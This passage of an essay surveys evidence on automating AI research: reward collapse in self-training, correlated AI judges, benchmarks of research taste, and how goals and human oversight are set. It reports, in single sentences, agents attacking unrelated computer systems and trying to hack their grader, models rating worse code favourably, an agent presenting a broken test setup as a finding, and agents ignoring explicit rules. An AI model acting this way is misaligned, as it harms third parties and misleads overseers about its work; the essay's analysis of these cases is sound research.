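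Wilson and colleagues tested how reward errors affect training by corrupting correct rewards and comparing the resulting update's direction with the one correct rewards produce. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1, but reversing 20% according to answer length reduced it to 0.29. At about 30%, the length rule produced an update that pointed slightly away from the correct one. Updates from majority-vote rewards scored about 1 on all five models, so the errors in those rewards were mostly unrelated to one another.

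This is good evidence against the simple ceiling described above. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a standard mathematics test. After 20 training updates on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would produce.

Training on correct answers still worked better, raising the majority answer's accuracy over the whole test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive updates were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. Their main comparison stopped after 20 updates, far too early to rule out the later declines that He and colleagues saw.

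If this explanation is right, the dangerous mistakes are those that affect many problems at once. In AI research, for example, a mistaken belief that a benchmark measures reasoning well would distort the judgement of every experiment that used it, and running more experiments of the same kind would not help.

### A collapse with an outside grader

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found that performance can collapse even with an outside grader. In this Meta study, released in June 2026, Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote solutions to programming problems. A program ran each solution and gave a reward only if it worked, so the models did not grade their own work.

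In one run of 200 updates, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 and then fell to nearly zero, although the training problems and the goal stayed the same. In Lin's interpretation, training first strengthened useful habits the model already had, then narrowed it to brittle patterns that had once earned rewards. The grader could score only what the model wrote, so it couldn't reward good solutions the model no longer produced.

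Lin then trained models in ten rounds of 20 updates, each starting from the result of the last, and compared several remedies:

| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Average success rate at the end | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5 |
| The same, with a memory of past rounds to guide the next | 13.8% | 5 |
| The same, with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem | 20.7% | 5 |
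| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

Under the early-stopping rule, each round started from the best version in the previous round and ended three updates after the point where the previous round had peaked. Rounds had to be stopped quickly because, on average, 78% of the fall within a round came in a single update. Combining the rule with GRPO helped in two of three runs, but the third fell to zero in its last round. In a separate test, penalising the model for moving away from an earlier version didn't prevent collapse and seemed to make recovery harder.

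These averages were all below the 25% at which the 200-update run started. A company could still have gone back to the original model.

The scores are noisy, though. Lin restarted training from the long run's best and collapsed versions, which ended at 81% and 0% but averaged 27% and 24% over the 20 new updates. The final scores therefore probably exaggerate the difference. The highest of 20 noisy scores will also usually be above the last one, even if the model's performance hasn't got worse. After five rounds of basic training, the larger models scored 12% on one set of unseen Python problems and 42% on another.

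Lin doesn't claim the pattern is universal. The evidence comes almost entirely from one family of models and one kind of task, and the long run that ended near zero was done only once. A single short run with another model, Gemma-3-4B, rose from 0% to 33% and fell back to 0%.

Even so, the study shows that an outside grader doesn't guarantee steady improvement, though the grader did reveal the decline. In majority-vote training, the reward is agreement among the model's answers, which can be highest when performance is worst, so a rule that stopped training at the peak reward would stop it far too late.

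### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a second model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of the faults in a set of research reports. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 4% of the faults, but if they make exactly the same errors, they still miss 20%.

Current models are well short of independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes. The usual formula for the number of independent votes is

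n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44. With that correlation, the two judges in the example would both miss about 11% of the faults, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 votes. Statistical corrections for shared errors don't seem to help reliably. In one study, they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, though another had better results.

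Training models together can make this worse. Pu and colleagues cite a system in which one model set tasks and another solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. They also describe work in which a model's reviews of its own code became more favourable as the code got worse.

A similar loop can form without any training. For example, an AI agent might test a new training method, get a good result by luck and record in the project's shared notes that the method works. If other agents then use the method in all their experiments and never run a comparison without it, their results can't show that it is useless. As more work comes to depend on the false finding, that work may look like support for it.

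Some evidence supports parts of this story. Pu and colleagues report that mistakes in a model's context can lead it to make similar ones later. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models got worse when they revised their reasoning without outside feedback, and in which reflecting on an answer reinforced a false belief. Most of this evidence comes from tasks much shorter than a research project, so it doesn't show how far a false finding would spread in one. An experiment can also contradict the notes, which a model cannot do by rereading its own answer, but a person or an agent has to run that experiment.

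### How much outside checking is enough

A modest amount of checking seems to be enough in some cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that rewarded the majority answer only if Lean, the proof checker, accepted a proof of it. One model trained this way, without human marking, averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with correct answers.

A verifier can also be useful without being very accurate. In another study they cite, only 25–39% of the answers a tool approved were correct. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse.

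A model can sometimes act as its own verifier. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of the rewards dipped around update 200 as the model began to exploit its own checks, then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A self-check can evidently help when checking is a different task from producing the answer, and an easier one. For research agents, this suggests having one rerun an experiment from scratch instead of asking five to read the same report.

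Training can also preserve minority answers until they can be checked. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) added a reward for rare answers to majority-vote training. Compared with training without this reward, the model kept more correct answers among its attempts but was less accurate on a single attempt. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration can't turn a wrong majority into a right one if it treats all answers alike. Preventing collapse takes less exploration early on. In their simplest model, with ten possible answers, it takes almost three times as much once the leading answer has a probability of one half as when all ten are equally likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a safeguard that also acts before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but its reward still depends on the model's own answers.

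Another study that Gupta and Joshi review gives the clearest figure for human input. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. For a training set the size of the one He and colleagues used, 20% would be about 3,400 answers, a small job for a large AI company.

Other cases needed more trusted grading. When a model had learned to exploit a flaw in its grader, using a trusted grader for every tenth update reduced a plateau in its progress to a delay. Preventing collapse required a trusted grader for every second update, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the flaw.

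Monitoring takes less work than training, because a company can test the model on a set of problems with known answers and stop the run if accuracy falls. About 100 problems would reveal a drop from 44% to 2%, but reliably detecting a two-point drop could take several thousand.

These experiments used mathematics and programming problems, most of which already had answers, so nobody had to work out those answers during training. In AI research, repeating an experiment may take the place of checking against a known answer. This takes more computing power but not necessarily a person.

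Someone or something would also have to choose what to check. A system that sent people only the cases it was unsure about would miss its most confident mistakes, which are the ones this kind of training strengthens. Random checks would catch some of them, but providing answers for a randomly chosen 20% of the problems wasn't enough to prevent collapse.

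## Research taste: choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing

Researchers usually have more ideas than computing power to test them, so they have to guess which problems, ideas and experiments will prove worthwhile before committing resources to them. Research taste is this kind of prediction, and choosing what to check is one part of it.

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for improving a model, 10 of which would work, and enough computing power to test 20 of them. If it chooses at random, it will find 2 of the good ideas on average. Now suppose a researcher with good taste chooses the 20, and 8 of them work. Choosing at random, the team would have needed about 80 experiments to find as many, so the researcher's taste helped as much as quadrupling the computing power would have.

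A company whose AI researchers had no taste could also make up for it, in this example, with four times as many chips. Weak taste would then make AI research slower and more expensive without making people necessary. But more chips can't help if none of the candidate ideas are good, or if no experiment can show which ones are.

The survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI similarly divides the choice of research direction into two tasks. The first is judging candidates that someone has already proposed, a verification problem that AI should get better at as verifiers improve. The second is deciding what is worth evaluating, which has to happen before any verifier can help. For example, comparing two mixtures of training data belongs to the first task, while noticing that models sometimes report tests they never ran, and deciding that this is worth measuring, belongs to the second. The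 agents that beat human researchers at reducing ten known faults in small models started only after people had made such decisions. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes the same division of labour, in which AI takes over the problems with a clear numerical score while people decide which scores are worth raising and why.

### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

AI systems do best when somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks where the problem was already chosen. They keep these tasks secret but published one they decided not to use. In it, the researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from an unfiltered pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

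To separate taste from programming ability, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 run all the experiments. The model being tested described an experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 ran it on a single chip and reported the result, and the model being tested decided what to try next. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours of chip time or five days had passed. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same rules and with the same AI programmer.

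A model's score is a multiplier that measures how much computing power it saves. If the best expert on a task took 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

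If the factor of 2.3 carried over to the largest laboratories, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as with the best human expert choosing the experiments. This estimate uses the equation that Tadepalli used, in which software progress is proportional to compute^0.45. The experiments in *TasteVal* ran one after another, so choosing better ones also saved waiting time, which more chips can't always do.

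The speed of the trend depends on the measure, though. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each model's final result was, regardless of how long it took, and that doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress slows late in a run. If an expert's last small gain took 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better may reach the same result in half the time.

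The tasks also have fast and reliable scoring, which frontier research often lacks. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data that models normally use to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The human experts never attempted the harder version, and they would probably have done worse on it too. Still, if these models depended entirely on having a score to improve, one would expect their multipliers to fall by much more than about half. The models mostly responded by building their own tests, and Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden data.

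The best human experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding which results to believe. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, and seldom abandoned an idea halfway except because of a bug.

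Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Forty hours of experiments may be too little for anyone to invent something.

In their most direct test of prediction, models received the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and had to predict each score. A simple baseline assumes that the next score will equal the last one, while random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models had closed about half the gap between that baseline and that limit. At the current rate, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. Prediction is therefore improving far more slowly than the multiplier, so much of the models' recent progress may come from something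 else, such as thinking of better experiments.

### When the researcher has taken a wrong turn

Anthropic has compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers in real investigations. Claude Mythos chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, but the comparison used cases where the researcher had gone wrong, so the figure is much less impressive than it looks.

In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, each with one good option and one bad one, a researcher chooses the good option 80 times. A model chooses it 64% of the time, regardless of what the researcher chooses, so it is worse overall. But on the 20 decisions the researcher got wrong, the model gets about 13 right, and it can't do worse than the researcher on any of them. Flipping a coin would get about 10 of those 20 right.

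The model in this example might still be useful for second opinions, since it would catch 13 of the 20 mistakes. But it would also flag about 29 of the 80 good decisions as mistakes, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Someone with research taste would have to pick out the real mistakes from the decisions it flagged.

Real decisions usually have more than two options, and a model that finds a better step than the one an experienced researcher chose has shown some ability. But the result doesn't show which of them chooses better in general. To measure that, Anthropic would need a random sample of decisions, including those the researcher got right.

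Knowing how each choice turned out would also help, but in an ordinary investigation nobody finds out what the rejected step would have led to. The test in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) has both outcomes because it uses pairs of attempts at a long task that share the same beginning. Shown the point where the two attempts diverge, a model picks the better next step, and the task's own grader determines which attempt ended better. The test is also designed to filter out pairs in which the better step is obvious without context.

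### Judging research proposals

For a whole project, following both paths can take months, so researchers usually rely on the opinions of other researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict those opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from 50 of the 135, in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

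Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the expert's preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would choose it in 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 scored only slightly higher than a model easily could by guessing. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model's score from guessing.

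Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and found that two of them scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With so few pairs, a below-chance score could plausibly be bad luck unless it is under about 40%.

If a score really is below chance, the model must have consistent preferences that differ from the experts'. Baig and colleagues found one such preference. Each proposal answered a particular question, and the models focused on how well it did so, although the instructions told both people and models not to. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it matched them on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A bias like this is probably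 easier to fix than ignorance of what makes research good, so the low scores may understate what the models know.

The 77% figure also makes the human standard look stronger than it is. When the researchers scored proposals alone, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion raised agreement to 68% among the judgements they were most confident about, and keeping only large score differences raised it further. The benchmark therefore leaves out most of the cases where experts would disagree, which real research committees also have to decide.

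Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. In the recorded discussions, one researcher turned out to have misread the proposal in 17% of cases. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 also reasoned briefly and apparently couldn't search the web. Longer reflection might help both people and Fable 5. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, though the other models didn't improve consistently.

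But 23% of the disagreements were about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% were about how to weigh importance against novelty and the chance of success. More careful reading would not resolve either kind of disagreement. The benchmark can show that models disagree with experts, but it can't show that the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals.

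### Finding a question

Few tests measure whether AI can find a good research question by itself. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for research agents grade them against work a person has already done, such as a published result. *Into the Unknown* was meant to cover open problems, but its agents also receive their direction from a scientist who wrote the original paper.

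Several studies from 2026 try to fill this gap by comparing models' ideas with those of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in choosing which papers to cite and 18% in matching the ideas. They often found the topics and general methods that a field took up, but rarely the specific approach.

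This measures whether a model proposes the same research as people in the field, which isn't quite the same as having good taste. It would count a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of as a miss and a fashionable mistake as a hit. Still, it is unlikely that nearly all the concrete plans people pursued were worse than what the models proposed.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares collections of ideas instead of single ones, and finds that models' ideas cover a much narrower range than people's. Each idea can look sensible by itself while the collection leaves out whole kinds of problems. For a company running many copies of one model, this narrow range could matter more than the quality of the average idea.

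Agents can already go from a question of their own to a finished paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent did this repeatedly, with people supplying only instructions and a sentence or two about the research area. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, with low marks for novelty and generality. The researchers did not check these reviews against human decisions, so the overall ratings could be too lenient or too harsh. The low marks for novelty are, however, consistent with the finding that models' ideas span a narrow range.

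The study that most clearly separates questions from methods comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall, without knowing which were which. For each pair, they chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

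GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. The graders still found most of the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

This pattern matches the split between judging candidates and deciding what deserves evaluation. But Hall and Myers also found that their human graders, doctoral students in the field, did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They consider two explanations. Models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or there may be no stable quality to learn. If the second is right, neither models nor people would be reliably better than the other at choosing questions.

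The value of a research question may be easier to judge in AI than in political science, because work on some AI questions eventually leads to better models, while a good answer in political science rarely leads to anything measurable.

### Carrying a whole project through

Research also requires taste between the first idea and the finished paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this with what it calls shadow evaluations. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

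Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and they had started well by proposing directions close to the authors' own. But they then tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, got negative results too weak to show much, and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They spent less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also ignored explicit rules, including a limit on paper length.

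A better reviewer would probably not have saved these projects. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, whereas an experienced researcher might have thrown out the experiment and designed a new one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approaches they had chosen themselves. They had also worked on their questions for months, while the agents had six days. No human newcomer attempted the questions under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show how far the agents were behind people with equally little time. Kirgis and colleagues have published most of their material so that others can judge it, and they argue that the papers were too poor for bias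 to explain the result.

Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model. On *TasteVal*, its multiplier was 0.84, a little over a third of Opus 5.5's. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. A fault in the first agent's software is therefore unlikely to explain them. Newer models might still do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on a larger set of papers.

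A more recent test found similar weaknesses. In November 2026, Epoch AI published results for six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of that standard on average and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

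*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code evidently worked, but a researcher with any feel for the subject would have suspected the setup before reporting a finding.

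"None met the standard" is less damning than it sounds, partly because of how Epoch selects its tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes every task that a model masters, models will keep failing the ones that remain. The test is also small. It had 11 tasks in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and some of them, such as graphic design, have little to do with choosing experiments.

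Average scores seem to be rising quickly. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next release gained about 17 points within weeks. But the last points may be harder to gain. Hong and colleagues note that models may be scoring their points on the easier items, since they can suggest promising directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

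### Does taste improve with scale?

Some people expect taste to develop like other abilities. They see it as mostly pattern recognition, learned from seeing many projects succeed and fail. Models have read far more papers than any person, so they may pick up taste as they get bigger and train longer, just as they learned to explain jokes. *TasteVal* supports this view for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not be training models for experimental taste yet, in which case the improvement is a by-product of general progress and could speed up once companies train for it.

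The opposing argument is that taste lacks a training signal. A program can score a proof or a piece of code, but not the importance of a research question. The true score, if there is one, arrives slowly. Half-hour experiments can give a model 48 results a day on one chip, while a two-year research programme gives one result and doesn't show what the money would have achieved elsewhere.

A developer could train on a faster substitute. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, as a measure of how much it helped its field:

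V(t) = dC/dt

where C is the number of citations so far. This needs no expert judges and is available for a huge number of papers. But papers also gain citations because they are fashionable or because their authors are famous, and a model trained to predict citations would learn to predict those things too. Training on experts' preferences has a different problem. If two experts agree only 53% of the time, most of what the model would learn from a single expert is that expert's personal opinion.

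The lack of a signal may be less serious than it sounds, because people have the same difficulty. A scientist might see the outcome of a few dozen projects in a career. If that is enough to develop good taste, a model that can learn from everyone's projects should not need many more. If it isn't enough, human taste may be much worse than researchers like to think, which would make it a poor reason to keep people involved. The low agreement among the experts in *TASTE* somewhat supports the second possibility.

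A project also involves hundreds of small choices about what to try next. For many of them, a company can run both options and compare the results, as in *The Tasteful Agent*. Training on such cases could teach an agent to repeat a surprising result or abandon a failing approach, skills that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. It is less clear that such training would teach an agent which project to start.

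So far the evidence fits a mixture of the two views. Models have improved fastest at choosing experiments for problems with a score and have hardly improved at judging proposals, which is what we would expect if progress depended on the training signal. The political science result is harder to explain by the training signal, because research designs have no automatic score either, yet models went from losing to Snyder to beating him within a few years. Skill at designing studies seems to have transferred from subjects with good feedback to one without it. Skill at choosing questions may be transferring more slowly, or the available tests may be too noisy to detect the improvement.

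A better test would ask successive models to choose between the same pairs of projects before anyone knew the results, and then carry out both projects in each pair. Developers would have to disclose whether they had trained the models on this kind of choice. If each new generation chose the more successful project more often without such training, scale would be the better explanation. If scores stayed near 50% until a company trained a model on the outcomes of past projects, the missing training signal would be the better explanation.

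Distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses would take about 200 pairs of projects, or 400 projects if each appears in only one pair. The human proposals that inspired those in *TASTE* allow $15,000 a month for computing over four months, so 400 projects would cost $24 million in computing, plus labour, some of which agents could now do. That is a lot for a university but very little for a company like Anthropic.

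Someone would still have to decide which of two projects was more successful. This is fairly easy if both were meant to make training more efficient. But if one made models cheaper to run and the other made them more honest, the answer depends on what people want AI to do, and more experiments won't settle that.

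## Goals: deciding what AI is meant to achieve

A researcher with good taste can predict which of two projects will work. Deciding which result would be worth having is a different task, although companies may call both "setting the direction".

Suppose a company has two versions of an AI research assistant. Version A takes 2 minutes to write a report, and when it has skipped a check, it admits this 90% of the time. Version B takes 6 minutes and admits it 99% of the time. Experiments can establish all four numbers. To choose a version, the company also has to decide how many percentage points of honesty it would give up to save a minute. If that number is w, version B is better when

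99 − 6w > 90 − 2w

which means when w is below 2.25. A manager who would give up one point per minute should choose B, and a manager who would give up three should choose A. They can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the choice.

Research can sometimes remove such a disagreement. If the omissions that A doesn't admit cause mistakes that take hours to fix, B saves time too, and both managers should choose it. An AI system could discover this, and it could also survey people to estimate their w. But the assistant's users might put w at 3 and the people who rely on the finished reports might put it at 1, and the survey wouldn't settle whose answer should count. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects like mathematics, but that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what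 tradeoffs to make".

### From human goals to human researchers

One argument that AI research will always need people starts from this distinction:

1. A research loop needs a goal, because without one no change counts as an improvement.
2. Neither experiments nor intelligence can determine what the goal should be.
3. The goals of AI should therefore come from people.
4. So AI research cannot run without people.

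The first premise is close to a definition. Some philosophers would dispute the second because they think a good enough reasoner could find the right answers to moral questions, but the premise is plausible for choices like the one between A and B. The third doesn't follow from the second, because if intelligence can't determine the right goal, human intelligence can't either. A better reason for the third is that people will have to live with the results.

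The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because they concern where goals should come from and the conclusion is about what a machine can do. A loop can run on a goal that people set once, as A-Evolve-Training did for several weeks. If the company in the example fixed w at 2, a system could keep choosing between new versions for years without asking anybody. That value might become wrong, for instance if hospitals started to use the reports, but the research would then continue in the wrong direction rather than stop.

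AI systems can also pursue targets that nobody gave them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. This suggests that they were still trying to get a high score, so the incident is weak evidence that an AI would invent its own purpose and organise research around it.

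A more careful version of the argument is that people find out what they want partly by seeing what they get, so nobody could write down the right goal once and leave. This fits current practice at OpenAI, which usually aims its specification of model behavior no more than three months ahead and revises it as complaints, failures and new products come in. Human goals probably do need regular human attention to stay good. But the loop would then depend on people's authority rather than their skill, as it does when company leaders decide how to divide the chips. It would stop without them only if somebody had arranged for it to stop.

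### Specifications, feedback and benchmarks

The most explicit way to set a goal for a model is to write it down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest about what they know and do, help people make their own choices, and work with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

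Some of OpenAI's rules for its models are fixed, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, while others are defaults that users can change. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking for an ethical justification. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. OpenAI argues that if models decided which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

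Dozens of employees have written parts of the Spec, anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and used their views to adjust the Spec, according to *Collective alignment* (2025). However, OpenAI still decides what goes into it.

A list of values doesn't supply a number like w. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. OpenAI does settle some conflicts. It says, for example, that models should be warm and polite but should not tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

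OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment on the many questions their instructions don't answer, which gives the models some influence over what the goal means in practice. OpenAI's Model Spec limits this influence. A model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. It must also support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so writing down a goal is only part of getting a model to pursue it.

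Human feedback sets goals less visibly than a written specification does. When a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, it also learns trade-offs that nobody wrote down. If the raters prefer quick, confident reports to slower ones that list the skipped checks, training will push the model towards the quick reports, even if the company's specification favours the slower ones.

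Choosing benchmarks also sets a goal for both researchers and models, because teams work to improve the scores their company watches. Any such score is a proxy and can fail to reflect what people wanted.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

A dispute of this kind broke out in mathematics in September 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the episode, comparing it to the chess match between the computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov.

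Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies' push to solve them as a benchmark is harming mathematics. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. Counting solved problems was therefore a fair way to measure progress in understanding. The signatories fear that AI will produce true-or-false answers faster and faster, without anyone doing the work that turns them into understanding.

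The AI systems did what the companies wanted and solved the problems, so this isn't reward hacking. The dispute is about whether the companies were right to want that.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agreed with it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that mathematicians could interpret AI's results together, as they already do with difficult human results.

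Part of this disagreement is factual. Mathematicians could find out in ten years whether large numbers of AI solutions had left researchers and students understanding more or less. The declaration warns of harm but gives no measurements of it. The other part is about how much an answer is worth if nobody understands it, which no study will settle. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the sort of academic credit that proofs have had. That would bring the measure closer to the aim of understanding, but it would still be a proxy, and AI may learn to write such explanations too.

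Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. This also applies to AI research, where a manager who doesn't know that models sometimes skip checks would never think to ask for skipped checks to be reported. People could keep the authority to set goals for AI but gradually lose the knowledge needed to set sensible ones.

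### Keeping people involved on purpose

If AI research can run without people, they will stay involved only if somebody decides that they should. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, argued in September 2026 for keeping them involved. Narayanan expects companies to hand over all the work they can specify, leaving people with the essential work in between that is hard to formalise. Narayanan calls the resulting human bottleneck "a good thing" because it keeps people in control. On this view, people don't have to take part in every task, as long as the whole process has enough points for human oversight and companies invest in human understanding.

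Fully autonomous self-improvement could remove those points, so Narayanan suggests that regulators target the closed loop itself, and considers this more important and more tractable than a limit based on computing power. It would be difficult to define how much human involvement is enough, because a company could satisfy a simple rule by having an employee sign off on every new model without reading anything. At Anthropic, people already read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that automatic monitors flag. A useful rule would have to cover what reviewers must understand and whether they can stop the process.

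In an essay also from September, Amodei calls on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The reasons are the agents' attacks and the growing role of AI in building AI, which Amodei says "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to Amodei because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can now observe many of the problems directly, so Amodei argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public time to decide how to use the technology.

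The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step makes promises easier to verify but doesn't by itself slow progress. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) doubts that the measures address the risk.

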